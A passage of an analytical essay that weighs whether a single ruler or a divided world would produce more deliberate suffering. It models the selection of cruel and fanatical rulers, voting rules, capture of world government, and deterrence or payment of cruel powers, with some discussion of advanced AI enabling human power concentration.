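We can't get a selection weight from such a list because it leaves out the dictators who weren't malevolent. If there were twenty dictators in total, ten malevolent ones would mean very strong selection, but if there were 500, ten would be 2 percent, about what we might get by picking people at random. Hindsight also distorts the count, because a malevolent ruler with a quiet reign might never be diagnosed.

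Althaus and Baumann name some counterexamples, rulers who rose within fairly autocratic systems and pursued relatively beneficial policies: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. Two of them hardly had to compete, since Marcus Aurelius was the previous emperor's adopted heir and Juan Carlos was Franco's chosen successor. Heirs can still be cruel, as Kim Jong-il was, but they don't have to beat ruthless rivals to gain power.

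### Coups and the largest prize

Dividing the world helps only if the contest for the whole favors cruel people more than the contests for the parts do. There are some reasons to expect this. *What is malevolence?* cites research in which all four Dark Tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, were associated with a stronger desire for power. A bigger prize should therefore attract more people with these traits, while many decent people wouldn't want to rule the world at all. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* similarly argues that people vary enormously in kindness, and that those willing to use AI to seize power are likelier than most to have dark traits.

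Althaus and colleagues make the same claim about fanatics. They think most fanatical rulers came to power through violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution did. Hitler is an exception, but he turned to elections only after his 1923 coup attempt failed. Fanatics are certain of their cause and despise compromise, so they are more willing to attempt a violent takeover. They may also be better at it, because they will use terror and propaganda, stick together and sometimes die for the movement.

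The selection weight depends on how often the people who seize power are fanatics, but this evidence only covers how fanatics gain power. Even if every fanatical ruler had come to power by force, fanatics might still be a small minority of those who did. Ambitious officers with no particular ideology carry out plenty of coups. Althaus and colleagues concede that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They add that AI might make coups less violent, which would tempt a wider range of people and so lower the weight.

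Some people think the difference in how much suffering fanatics and others would cause as rulers matters far more than the difference in how often they try to seize power. Suppose 2 percent of people are fanatics and a fanatic is 1.5 times as likely as anyone else to seize power. Then about 3 percent of those who seize power are fanatics. If a fanatical ruler causes 1,000 units of suffering and any other ruler causes 1, that 3 percent accounts for 97 percent of the expected suffering. If fanatics were no more likely than others to seize power, they would still account for 95 percent of it.

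That is a strong argument for caring about who ends up in power, but it doesn't favour either one ruler or many. If harm is proportional to resources, a fanatic with a twentieth of the world's resources is also 1,000 times worse than an ordinary ruler with the same share, so this ratio doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison could be affected if cruel people were more likely to gain power in one of the two worlds, but Althaus and colleagues think that difference may be small.

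The largest prize might instead go to somebody better. Conquering a province may take only a loyal gang, but ruling the world would probably take a broad coalition, and fanatics are bad at building coalitions because they treat moderates as weak or corrupt. Their dogmatism also leads to serious mistakes. The Nazis' nuclear programme failed partly because they rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". In the online debate about AI and power, the participant who made the low guess about sadism points out that people often gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative. But these qualities are easier to fake than to have, and somebody with Machiavellian traits may be good at faking them.

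The number of rounds of competition also matters, and a divided world doesn't necessarily have fewer. If the powers keep fighting and the cruel ones are more likely to win, each round of conquest shifts territory towards them, much as each round of a contest for a single prize favours cruel contestants. That competition ends once a sole ruler has no rivals.

### Whether power changes the person who holds it

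The contest model treats character as fixed, but the winner may change after winning. If a share c of decent winners become cruel, and a share r of cruel winners reform, the chance that the ruler ends up cruel goes from q to

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)c.

With q = 9.3 percent, corrupting a tenth of the decent winners would roughly double the chance of a cruel ruler, to 18 percent. Reforming half of the cruel winners would halve it. As with selection, these changes affect the choice between one ruler and many only if sole power changes people differently than local power does.

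If power corrupts, as the old saying goes, a sole ruler would change for the worse. The usual explanation is that people behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Over time, those pressures also shape what people want. A powerful person escapes them. Subordinates stop complaining and start hiding bad news, and desires that were once too risky to act on can grow. A local ruler may be just as free of pressure from their own subjects but, unlike a sole ruler, still has neighbours whose opinion and trade are worth something.

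A 2026 essay by the same participant in the online debate, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues the opposite, that competition for power corrupts people whereas secure power "purifies" them. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.) Every ruler in history could lose power, and for many that meant death or torture for themselves and their families. Their advisers also had strong reasons to flatter them. Somebody who controlled a loyal superintelligence and had no rivals would have neither problem. They could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, ask for the truth whenever they wanted it, and reflect for centuries. Since most people have more goodwill than ill will, he expects such a person to become kinder.

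He doesn't claim that this is safe. He puts the chance that a truly horrible person gains control at 1 to 10 percent, an estimate he describes as very uncertain. He also doesn't think security would reform such a person. Reflection makes a person's values more coherent, which is bad if they mostly wish others harm. In the formula, secure power would lower c but have little effect on r.

Much of his historical case is that past rulers rarely caused suffering for its own sake. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money, Leopold II wanted rubber from the Congo, and Mao's campaign against sparrows was incompetent rather than malicious. A ruler with a superintelligence would need nobody's labour and would make fewer mistakes. Some of this evidence is thin, since by his own account everything he knows about Russian serfdom comes from asking two AI models. He also says that deaths from badly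 managed famines outnumber deaths from malice by at least ten to one. Mao's China doesn't fit that ratio. The Great Leap Forward caused roughly 30 million deaths, fewer than the 35 million killings in Rummel's central estimate. Even Rummel's lowest estimate gives a ratio of only five to one, although many of the killings he counts had some motive other than malice.

Greed and incompetence mostly explain suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake, so removing them would be an enormous improvement but wouldn't reduce deliberate suffering. Stalin ordered the loved ones of some of his victims to watch them being tortured. Hitler had the hanging of plotters against him filmed, and watched the film after they were dead. Neither man seems to have gained anything except satisfaction. A defender of secure power could reply that a Hitler whom nobody could threaten would have had no plotters to hang,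 but he also wanted to hurt many other people.

One commenter on the essay objects that its argument excuses too much, because most people resist temptations to hurt others for pleasure or profit, and rulers who gave in were bad people whatever their incentives. The author replies that profit would no longer be a motive. Another objection from the online debate is that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something in their life hurts, and a ruler with endless distractions might never bother. The commenter who raised it compares such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never has to grow up. Others note that people who are perfectly safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might keep fighting for admiration long after winning every other fight.

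The record of actual rulers gives some support to both sides. Rummel found that governments kill far more when nothing restrains them, which fits the view that power corrupts. He also found that they do most of their killing during or just after wars and revolutions, which fits the view that threats make rulers worse. In North Korea, one family has ruled since 1948 and still runs prison camps. That counts against the idea that rulers become less cruel the longer they hold power, but the Kims have always had powerful enemies abroad, so their power was never secure in the sense the essay requires. No ruler has ever been that secure, so the essay's main claim can't be tested directly.

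Both theories may matter little for the worst rulers. Althaus and colleagues point out that Hitler, Lenin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they ruled. Hitler set out his racial doctrine and his case for violence in *Mein Kampf*, almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906. Power gave these men the means to act on views they already had, and the contest for power did not keep them out.

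## Sharing control of one state versus dividing the world

Spreading power more widely can mean two things. Many people could own separate parts of the world's resources, each free to do as they like with their own part, or many people could control the same resources together, for example by voting. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, but no citizen acting alone could do much with its resources.

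Suppose five people have 100 units of resources between them, and each has a 10 percent chance of being cruel, independently of the others. If one of the five, picked at random, rules everything, the expected amount in cruel hands is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. If each of the five owns 20 units, it is 5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10 units again. But if they hold all 100 units in common and decide by majority vote, nothing goes to cruelty unless at least three of them are cruel. The chance of that is

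10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. The expected amount spent on cruelty falls from 10 units to 0.9.

Voting helps because a cruel minority loses its share. One cruel owner among five keeps 20 units, while one cruel voter among five usually gets nothing. A kind minority loses its share in the same way, so voting makes things worse if most people are cruel. Both effects are stronger with more voters:

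| Chance that each person is cruel | One ruler or separate owners | Majority of 5 | Majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.0001% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 83% |

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result for juries in 1785. A majority of independent jurors is more reliable than a single juror if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong.

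A world can also be both divided and democratic. If 20 equal countries each have a council of five like this one, expected cruelty is still 0.9 units, because n cancels as before. The voting inside each country lowers the total, and the number of countries makes no difference. If one cruel country is enough to do all the harm, the number of countries does matter. Councils would cut the chance that at least one of the 20 is cruel from 88 percent to 16 percent, but with a single world council the chance of a cruel government would be only 0.9 percent.

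### Votes that aren't independent

The 0.9 percent figure holds only if the five people decide independently. Suppose instead there is a 40 percent chance that they all think alike, perhaps because they belong to one movement, and that otherwise they vote independently. The chance of a cruel decision is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.86, or about 4.5 percent. If they always think alike, it is 10 percent, the same as under a dictator.

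This is a realistic worry for small groups. Forethought points out in *The value of moral diversity* that a few people who seize power together are likely to be close-knit and from similar backgrounds, such as employees of the same AI laboratory. Such people differ from one another much less than five randomly chosen humans would.

A dominant leader does similar damage. If one of the five always copies the leader's vote, the chance of a cruel decision rises from 0.9 to 2.8 percent. If two do, the leader decides everything and the chance is 10 percent. The chance could easily be higher, because leaders aren't a random sample. If cruel people are five times as likely as others to win the leadership, it is 36 percent, and five separate owners would be much safer.

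A cruel minority can also bargain. If two members of the council oppose two others on taxes, schools and everything else, either side might let a cruel fifth member run the prisons in return for the deciding vote. The simple calculation leaves this out because it treats every decision as a separate vote on cruelty.

Requiring unanimity would block most of these routes, because all five would have to be cruel, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000. But unanimity also makes existing policies harder to end. If the state has inherited a system of torture, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five is cruel and vetoes its abolition.

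### A population in which a fifth want eternal punishment

Suppose 20 percent of a population want evil people to suffer forever. In its Chinese, Saudi and Turkish samples, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* found a similar share of consistent answers in favour of creating hell. If a dictator is chosen at random, this group has a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. If resources are divided equally among the whole population, the group is certain to control 20 percent of them. Under majority rule, it controls nothing as long as it remains a minority.

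A parliament chosen by lot would fall in between. Supporters of eternal punishment would have a majority about 5.8 percent of the time with five members and about 0.1 percent of the time with 21.

Whether these people are a minority depends partly on how the question is worded. In the Pakistani sample, just over half agreed that we should create hell, but only about a tenth answered the follow-up questions consistently. A referendum on the first question alone would have passed, but a constitution that required a second vote on the details (who, how much and for how long) might have blocked the proposal.

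Whether division reduces deliberate suffering also depends on where the borders are. Suppose the world has ten regions with equal populations and resources. In three of them, 60 percent of people want eternal punishment, and in the other seven only 3 percent do, or about 20 percent overall. These supporters would be outvoted in a single democratic state, but if each region became an independent democracy, they would win in three and control 30 percent of the world's resources. Division among democracies can therefore increase deliberate suffering even if harm is proportional to the resources its supporters control.

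The opposite can happen if the supporters are a majority of the world's population. With 80 percent support in seven regions and 13 percent in the other three, they would have about 60 percent overall. A single democratic state would give them control of all ten regions, but ten separate states would leave three regions outside their control.

Some economists doubt that the form of government matters this much. Caplan (2008) describes Ludwig von Mises's view that every politician, autocrat or democrat, has to give people what they want, so bad policies would come from public opinion. If that were strictly true, a dictator who wanted eternal punishment could not impose it over the objections of 80 percent of the population. Stalin's and Mao's campaigns of terror against their own officials and supporters are hard to explain this way, though both men had many sincere followers.

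### Deaths by type of government

The historical record fits the idea that shared control restrains cruelty. Althaus and colleagues sorted deaths from mass violence since 1800 by the kind of regime responsible. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of private life as well as politics, caused 60 percent of the deaths, or 153 million. Other authoritarian regimes caused 30 percent, or 76 million. Democracies caused less than 3 percent, and non-governmental groups caused the rest.

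Hadshar gives a plausible reason in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours. Democracy usually stops small groups of extremists from using the state to commit atrocities because a democratic government, unlike the Khmer Rouge, needs a large part of the population to support its general direction.

However, the percentages are shares of all deaths, so a kind of regime that ruled few people would have a small share even if it were just as murderous as the others. Democracies were rare for much of this period. If they governed 10 percent of the people over the two centuries, a 3 percent share of the deaths would make them about a quarter as deadly per head as other regimes. If they governed only 3 percent, they would be no better than average. Totalitarian regimes look terrible on either assumption because they were rare too, with Hitler ruling for 12 years, Stalin for 29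 and Mao for 27.

Whether the political system caused the killing is harder to say. Fanatical actors were responsible for 138 million of the 153 million deaths under totalitarian regimes, or about 90 percent. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics set out to build totalitarian states because they can hardly grant equal rights to people they consider irredeemably evil. If so, some of the difference in killing between democracies and dictatorships reflects who founded them. The democracies might have been peaceful partly because fewer of their people wanted mass murder.

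Althaus and colleagues, who stress that they aren't historians, are also unsure about many of their classifications. Reclassifying one or two of the largest events could change the totals by millions, but it probably wouldn't close the gap between 60 percent and 3 percent.

We can't infer from this evidence whether one state is better than many, because every regime in the data ruled part of a divided world. Nor can we infer that weaker government is safer. In *Is Federalism the Solution?* (Cato Unbound, 2019), the economists Mark Koyama and Noel Johnson agree with a critic that mass killing can result from the absence of a state as well as from a powerful one.

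### Paying for what everyone wants

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, describes how shared control can also change what people do with resources they already own. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit themselves, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

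In their main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, and nobody cares about anyone else's simulations. Everyone also values galaxies full of flourishing people, but only a thousandth as much per galaxy. Acting alone, each owner chooses the simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If they all agree to choose flourishing instead, each owner gets 1,000 units, because there are a million flourishing galaxies and each is worth 0.001 units to every owner.

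The agreement would benefit any group of more than 1,000 owners. A single dictator would never choose flourishing, because they would always value their own simulations more. This is why Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor want power spread widely.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor don't want power to be fragmented, though. If a million people each owned a galaxy, each would do best if the others contributed to flourishing while they kept their own galaxy for simulations. If enough people try this, the agreement to contribute collapses. Governments have traditionally solved this problem by taxing everybody. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor hoped at first that voluntary contracts between people with very advanced AI could replace taxes, but they now think the problem is surprisingly hard to avoid. Somebody might alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared goal and had no reason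 to contribute. They therefore favour distributing power broadly under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for, and warn against dividing the world into millions of independent political units with no way to compel anyone to contribute.

The result depends on what people want. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor tested several other assumptions about preferences and found that spreading power sometimes reduced spending on shared goals, while the ability to coordinate never did. For example, suppose everyone keeps the first 5 units they have for themselves. A dictator with 100 units has 95 left for a shared goal, but 20 people with 5 units each have nothing left.

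More importantly for deliberate suffering, a shared goal may be terrible, and Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor name sadism as a possibility. If enough people want something even slightly, they may devote nearly all their resources to it, so a weak but common wish for cruelty could be more dangerous than a strong but rare one.

A majority wouldn't have to share this wish either. Suppose that 200,000 of the million owners would like to see the wicked suffer, and that each values a galaxy of punishment at a thousandth of a galaxy of their own simulations. Acting alone, none of them would use their galaxy for punishment. But if all 200,000 can make a binding agreement, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets 200,000 galaxies of punishment, which they value as much as 200 galaxies of simulations. They would then use a fifth of all the galaxies for punishment.

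Under a common government, the other 800,000 could forbid this or tax the group to pay for something else. Such a minority is therefore most dangerous in a world with separate holdings, strong private contracts and no common government. If the group had 600,000 members, a common government would be the greater danger, because the group could use it to tax the other 400,000 and spend that money on punishment too.

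People with unusual values may well prefer these smaller agreements. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor give the example of a nationalist who values the good of their nation 100 times as much as flourishing in general. This person would rather make a deal with a billion fellow nationalists than with 10 billion people of all nations. A sect that hates unbelievers could make the same choice.

### How many people should hold power

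In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought treats this as a rough result from simple models and suspects that the best number is higher, partly because those who gain concentrated power are often the wrong people.

Several benefits of having more powerholders level off at different points. A lone ruler may be surrounded by flatterers, but 10 to 100 equals would probably be enough to provide honest disagreement. Rare moral insights might require up to 10,000 people, and agreements to fund moral public goods up to a million.

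The main drawback of a larger group is that it is more likely to include a "destroyer", someone who would ruin the future for everyone. Forethought guesses that destroyers make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people, with each order of magnitude equally likely. On that assumption, the chance of at least one destroyer is about 9 percent among 10,000 powerholders, 56 percent among a million and 98 percent among 100 million. When Forethought adds destroyers to its model of the people who would fill distant space with flourishing, the best number of powerholders is about 10,000.

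This is the weakest-link case again, and it applies only if one person can act alone. A destroyer with a private galaxy and a suitable weapon might be able to, but one with a single vote in a million couldn't. The same million people therefore pose very different risks as independent owners than as voters. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that anyone could do such damage alone, because the other powerholders would probably foresee the danger and demand safeguards before letting a potential destroyer leave the solar system.

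### Capture of a shared government

The usual objection to a world government is that somebody could take it over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls this the "tyranny argument". Suppose one person might seize control of the five-person council in the example, and that whoever does so has a 36 percent chance of being cruel. The council would still be safer than five separate owners unless the chance of a takeover was above about 26 percent.

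That comparison makes division look better than it is, because separate states can be captured too. If world and national governments were equally easy to capture, by the same sort of people and for the same length of time, expected suffering would be the same either way. Anyone making the objection needs a reason to think that a captured world government would be worse than an equal share of captured national ones.

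In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarianism would last much longer without an outside world. Stalin's and Mao's systems softened only when new leaders took over, even though living conditions had been far worse earlier. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let farming in China become private in practice.

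Caplan thinks these successors had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can try to hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and no better society for its officials to envy, so it could stagnate indefinitely.

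The length of a tyranny could by itself make a large difference. Suppose every democratic government, national or global, has a 1-in-1,000 chance of capture each year. If a captured country becomes free again after 40 years on average, each country spends about 4 percent of its time under tyranny. If a captured world government takes 1,000 years on average to become free again, the whole world spends half its time under tyranny.

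Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25 percent if that number falls to one. Much of this 250-fold gap is true almost by definition, since a *world* totalitarian government can hardly exist while there are as many countries as today. A divided world could contain many totalitarian states without counting towards the 0.1 percent. For expected suffering, it would be better to compare the 25 percent with the share of people who would live under totalitarian regimes in a divided world. Today's three clearly fanatical governments rule about 2 percent of humanity. If that share stayed constant, the gap would still be about twelvefold.

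Having more than one state might not be enough. Caplan discusses George Orwell's *1984*, where three totalitarian powers share the world and fight endlessly. Their officials never see a better society, and the war helps to keep up enthusiasm. With more countries, at least one is more likely to liberalise and make the others look bad.

A totalitarian government isn't necessarily a cruel one. Caplan accepts that drugs or genetic engineering could make people so docile that the regime would have little need for brutality. This might remove the violence that rulers use to stay in power, but a ruler who enjoys violence would still have a reason to inflict it.

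Bostrom replied to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. For example, it could stop one country from using a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to conquer the rest. Caplan answered that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do that, so world government will come about democratically or not at all. He thought the danger would begin after the democratic founding, when the new government might decay with no free countries left outside it.

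Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is closer to Bostrom on this point. It argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) might become a world government without anyone planning it, if AI then improved itself fast enough. If one company ran the project, its chief executive could become a dictator. Forethought would prefer that a coalition of democratic governments run it, under a temporary agreement they would have to renegotiate later.

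MacAskill defended this idea in an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026. He thinks that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during this period, but that all five are unlikely to. If each country has an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that all five become authoritarian is 0.03 percent, and the chance that at least three do is 5.8 percent. But democracies may fail together. Althaus and colleagues note that measures of democracy have been falling in many countries since about 2004. MacAskill also admits a "huge tension" between wanting such a project and fearing concentrated power.

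The coalition's safety would depend heavily on its voting rules. If one country held more than half the votes, a coalition of five governments would be no safer than a single government. Forethought wants to weight votes so that small countries don't have far too much influence for their size, and then fix the weights so that a country can't take over by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

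It also raises a concern about including every country. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people approved of being governed by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, only 31 percent did. Most of the 64 percent presumably don't want a cruel ruler, but a majority that approves of such government could vote to end majority rule. The chance of cruelty would then depend on who won power.

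Federalism is another possible safeguard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern supporters of world government generally want gradual reforms towards a federation or a global democracy, and don't want to abolish states. The law professor Ilya Somin is sceptical, arguing in an essay for FEE, a free-market foundation, that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have gained much power over time, and that constitutional limits often give way in a crisis. All three are still democracies, so his examples are better evidence that federations centralise than that they become tyrannies. Somin guesses on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 percent.

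Past experience may be a poor guide if rulers stop needing other people. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that seizing a government has so far required many people's help. A large enough workforce of obedient AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help. If nobody needed citizens' labour, they could no longer resist by going on strike either. Hadshar's proposed safeguards include training AI systems to follow the law rather than simply obey whoever is in charge, and giving legislatures and auditors access to the most capable systems.

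## What other powers can do about a cruel one

Most of the calculations so far assume that a cruel power in a divided world can do as it likes with its own share. In practice, its neighbours might threaten it, invade it, pay it to stop, or take in the people who flee. A cruel ruler of the whole world would have no such neighbours. But rival powers can also go to war and extort one another, whereas a sole ruler has nobody to fight.

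One formula covers both effects. Let s be the average fraction of cruelty that other powers prevent, and let X be the extra harm that comes from having rivals. If harm is proportional to resources, with one unit of suffering for each unit spent on cruelty, a divided world has

expected harm = pR(1 − s) + X,

compared with pR under a single ruler. In the running example, pR is 5. If other powers prevent 40 percent of the cruelty, 3 units remain, and division lowers expected harm only if X is below 2. If they prevent 10 percent, X has to be below 0.5. Nobody has good estimates of s or X, and both could change enormously with technology.

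X includes some harm that isn't strictly deliberate suffering. Soldiers who die in a war over territory, for example, suffer because somebody wanted land. But it would be odd to choose a divided world because it contains less cruelty and then ignore the wars that come with it.

A cruel power probably won't stop its neighbour's cruelty, so it again matters whether powers tend to be cruel together. Suppose two powers hold 50 units each, each has a 5 percent chance of being cruel, and a decent neighbour would prevent 40 percent of the other's cruelty. If the two are independent, expected harm before adding X is 0.095 × 50 × 0.6 + 0.0025 × 100 = 3.1. If they are always alike, a cruel power never has a decent neighbour, and expected harm is 5, the same as under a single ruler.

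### Deterrence and invasion

Threats work best on a cruel power that also wants other things. Suppose a power would get 5 units of satisfaction from spending all its resources on cruelty, and 4 from spending them all on palaces. Its neighbours threaten to overthrow it if it chooses cruelty, and if they succeed, it will lose everything before it can spend any of it. It does better to build palaces if the neighbours have more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding. If palaces would give it only 1 unit of satisfaction, the neighbours need more than an 80 percent chance.

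Some fanatics would be even harder to deter, because someone who expects paradise as a reward for dying has little reason to fear an invasion. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites interviews with failed suicide bombers, many of whom literally believed in heaven and hell.

A threat that works causes little suffering because nobody has to carry it out. An invasion causes more, and that suffering has to be counted against the cruelty it prevents. If an invasion has a 50 percent chance of preventing 5 units of suffering, it prevents 2.5 units on average, so it makes things worse if the fighting causes 3. Invading looks much better if the regime would otherwise last for centuries, since the war would probably be far shorter.

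Invasions ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, but cruelty at home was not the main reason for either war. The United States joined the Second World War only in late 1941, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and Althaus and colleagues think it might have stayed out if the Axis powers had made fewer strategic mistakes. Vietnam invaded Cambodia after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border. A ruler who is cruel only at home gives other countries much less reason to act. For example, no country has invaded North Korea over its prison camps since the Korean War ended in 1953.

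Neighbours can also reduce cruelty by taking people in, so emigration is one part of s. But North Korea and wartime Nazi Germany stopped people from leaving, and a victim the ruler creates inside a computer can't flee.

### Why other powers often do nothing

Whether other powers intervene depends on how hard it would be and how much they care. Suppose each of 19 neighbours would give up to 0.2 units of resources to end a regime's cruelty, for a total of 3.8. Together they would gain from an invasion that took 2 units, but not from one that took 10. Even the 2-unit invasion might not happen if each neighbour waits for the others to contribute.

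North Korea is very dangerous to invade because it can threaten enormous damage in return. Its neighbours would have to care very much about the prisoners to accept that risk.

Norms can stop powers from intervening even when they have the means. Althaus and colleagues list isolationism, which has often been popular in the United States, and the worry that interfering abroad amounts to colonialism or cultural imperialism. People may be especially hesitant to act against an ideology associated with a particular religion or culture, because they don't want to look intolerant. Althaus and colleagues consider tolerance and respect for national sovereignty valuable on the whole. Respect for sovereignty also discourages invasions with much worse motives, so weakening it would probably raise X as well as s.

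Other powers may not care about the suffering a cruel one causes. Althaus and colleagues compare this to the suffering of wild animals, which most people would rather not intervene to stop. They also think doubts about whether digital minds can suffer might weaken the case for intervention. If so, a ruler who tormented only simulated people might meet hardly any resistance, even from powers that would go to war over the same treatment of humans.

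Other powers sometimes help a cruel one. The Western Allies helped Stalin because they needed him against Hitler. During the Cold War, the United States backed coups against elected left-leaning governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, despite its democratic principles. Not all the rulers who benefited from such policies were cruel in the sense used here, but the policies show that rivalry can make s negative. If outside help made cruel powers 10 percent more harmful, expected harm would be 5.5 before counting any wars.

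There is also reason to think s could be substantial. CLR suggests that enforcing a few basic rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming others, would plausibly prevent the worst outcomes even among powers with very different values. Such a rule requires much less agreement than a common government, though somebody would still have to enforce it.

### When defence is stronger than attack

People who study war often worry about weapons that favour the attacker, because a power that can win by striking first has a reason to do so. In the same post on risk factors for CLR, Baumann argues that strong defence also increases s-risks and may even be the bigger concern. A power that nobody can successfully attack can harm its own subjects without fear of invasion.

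He thinks such a future is not unlikely. If civilisation spreads across the universe under several independent powers, the distances between galaxies may make attacks very difficult. A fleet that crossed millions of light-years would have to slow down in full view of the defenders, then fight them while they had all their industry nearby.

Strong defence lowers s, but it also lowers X by making wars less attractive. With perfect defence and no contact of any kind, both would be zero, and expected harm would be pR, exactly as under a single ruler. Whether strong defence is worse than strong attack therefore depends on which of the two changes more:

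| Situation | s | X | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is easy, few wars | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Attack is easy, many wars | 0.4 | 3 | 6 |
| Defence is strong | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4.85 |

Baumann's concern is justified if the first row describes a world where attack is easy, but not if the second row does. He offers his view as a judgment, without estimating how often easy attack would lead to war. The second row also leaves out the possibility that one of those wars ends with a cruel power ruling everything.

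### Regimes that could last indefinitely

People have rarely overthrown the cruel regimes that ruled them. Althaus and colleagues cite Chenoweth and Stephan's finding that nonviolent protest has overthrown many regimes, but they note that it has never overthrown the most totalitarian and fanatical ones. Iran's regime has survived since 1979, and North Korea's for even longer. If subjects can't remove a cruel ruler, outside powers may be the only check, which is a reason to have some.

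Advanced AI could make such regimes even harder to remove, through mass surveillance, propaganda, censorship and control of the economy and army. If AI also kept the dictator alive, and outside powers could not or would not intervene, Althaus and colleagues think a fanatical regime might survive forever.

How long a regime lasts can matter more for s than how much its neighbours restrain it in any given year. Suppose a cruel regime would survive for 1,000 years if left alone. If other powers have a 2 percent chance of ending it each year, it lasts about 50 years on average, and they prevent 95 percent of its cruelty. If strong defence cuts their chance to 1 in 10,000 a year, the regime lasts about 950 years on average, and they prevent only 5 percent. This assumes that no equally cruel regime takes its place.

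Present-day regimes may therefore be a poor guide to s in either direction. Outsiders seem to prevent almost nothing in North Korea, but the regime has lasted less than a century. If a regime could last a million years, its neighbours would have far more time to find a way to intervene, provided their chances of success didn't keep falling.

### Paying a cruel power to stop

Even if other powers can't stop a cruel power by force, they can offer it resources to give up cruelty. The cruel power with 5 units values other uses of its resources 0.8 times as much as cruelty, so it needs 5/0.8 = 6.25 units to be as satisfied without cruelty. An extra 1.25 units would match what it gives up, and slightly more would break the tie. If 19 other powers with 5 units each split this equally, each would give about 0.07 units, or 1.3 percent of what it owns.

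Other powers could pay a cruel one to create less suffering. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) discusses exchanges like this, which are possible only because the parties have different moral views. In one of its examples, a vegetarian could pay people to give up meat if they wouldn't find it very hard. They are better off with the money, and she thinks the world is better too. The possibility of such payments is an advantage of a divided world, because under a cruel singleton the ruler already controls everything that anyone could offer.

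The price depends on how much the cruel power likes its alternatives. If other uses are worth v times as much to it as cruelty, it wants 5(1/v − 1) extra units. The same number determines how easily others could deter it:

| Value of other uses (v) | Chance of overthrow needed to deter it | Payment needed | Cost to each of 19 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.25 | 0.07 |
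| 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 20 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95 | 5 |

In the last row, the other powers would have to hand over everything they have. The cruel power would then rule the world, and nobody could make it keep its promise to be kind.

These amounts are the least the cruel power would accept. If the others would give up to 4 units to end the cruelty and the minimum is 1.25, the two sides can settle on any amount in between, though they may lose some of the benefit if they bargain badly. Partial deals are also possible. A ruler who is nearly sated with cruelty would accept little to give up the last part of it, even if no offer would persuade them to give up the first part.

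#### Sadists, fanatics and things that aren't for sale

In *Moral Market Design*, Krauss (2019) argues that we should pay people to stop doing things that we think are wrong but they think are morally neutral. Both sides are then better off by their own standards, and neither thinks the deal makes the world morally worse. A sadist who has no moral views about torture might therefore accept payment to stop.

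A fanatic who believes that heretics ought to suffer would see a payment to stop as a bribe to neglect a duty. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade against anything else "sacred", and Althaus and colleagues consider them close to a defining feature of fanaticism. Offering people money for a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise. Tomasik is a little more hopeful because people seem readier to give up one sacred value in return for another. For example, a regime that would refuse any sum of money to spare unbelievers might spare them in exchange for a holy city.

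Offering a substitute may also help. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature as it is, negotiating with people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Some of the ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals that stop being conscious the moment another animal eats them. Similarly, a ruler who likes the spectacle of gladiators might be content with convincing fakes. But a fake would satisfy a sadist in Buhler's sense only if the sadist were deceived into thinking it was real.

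#### Trust

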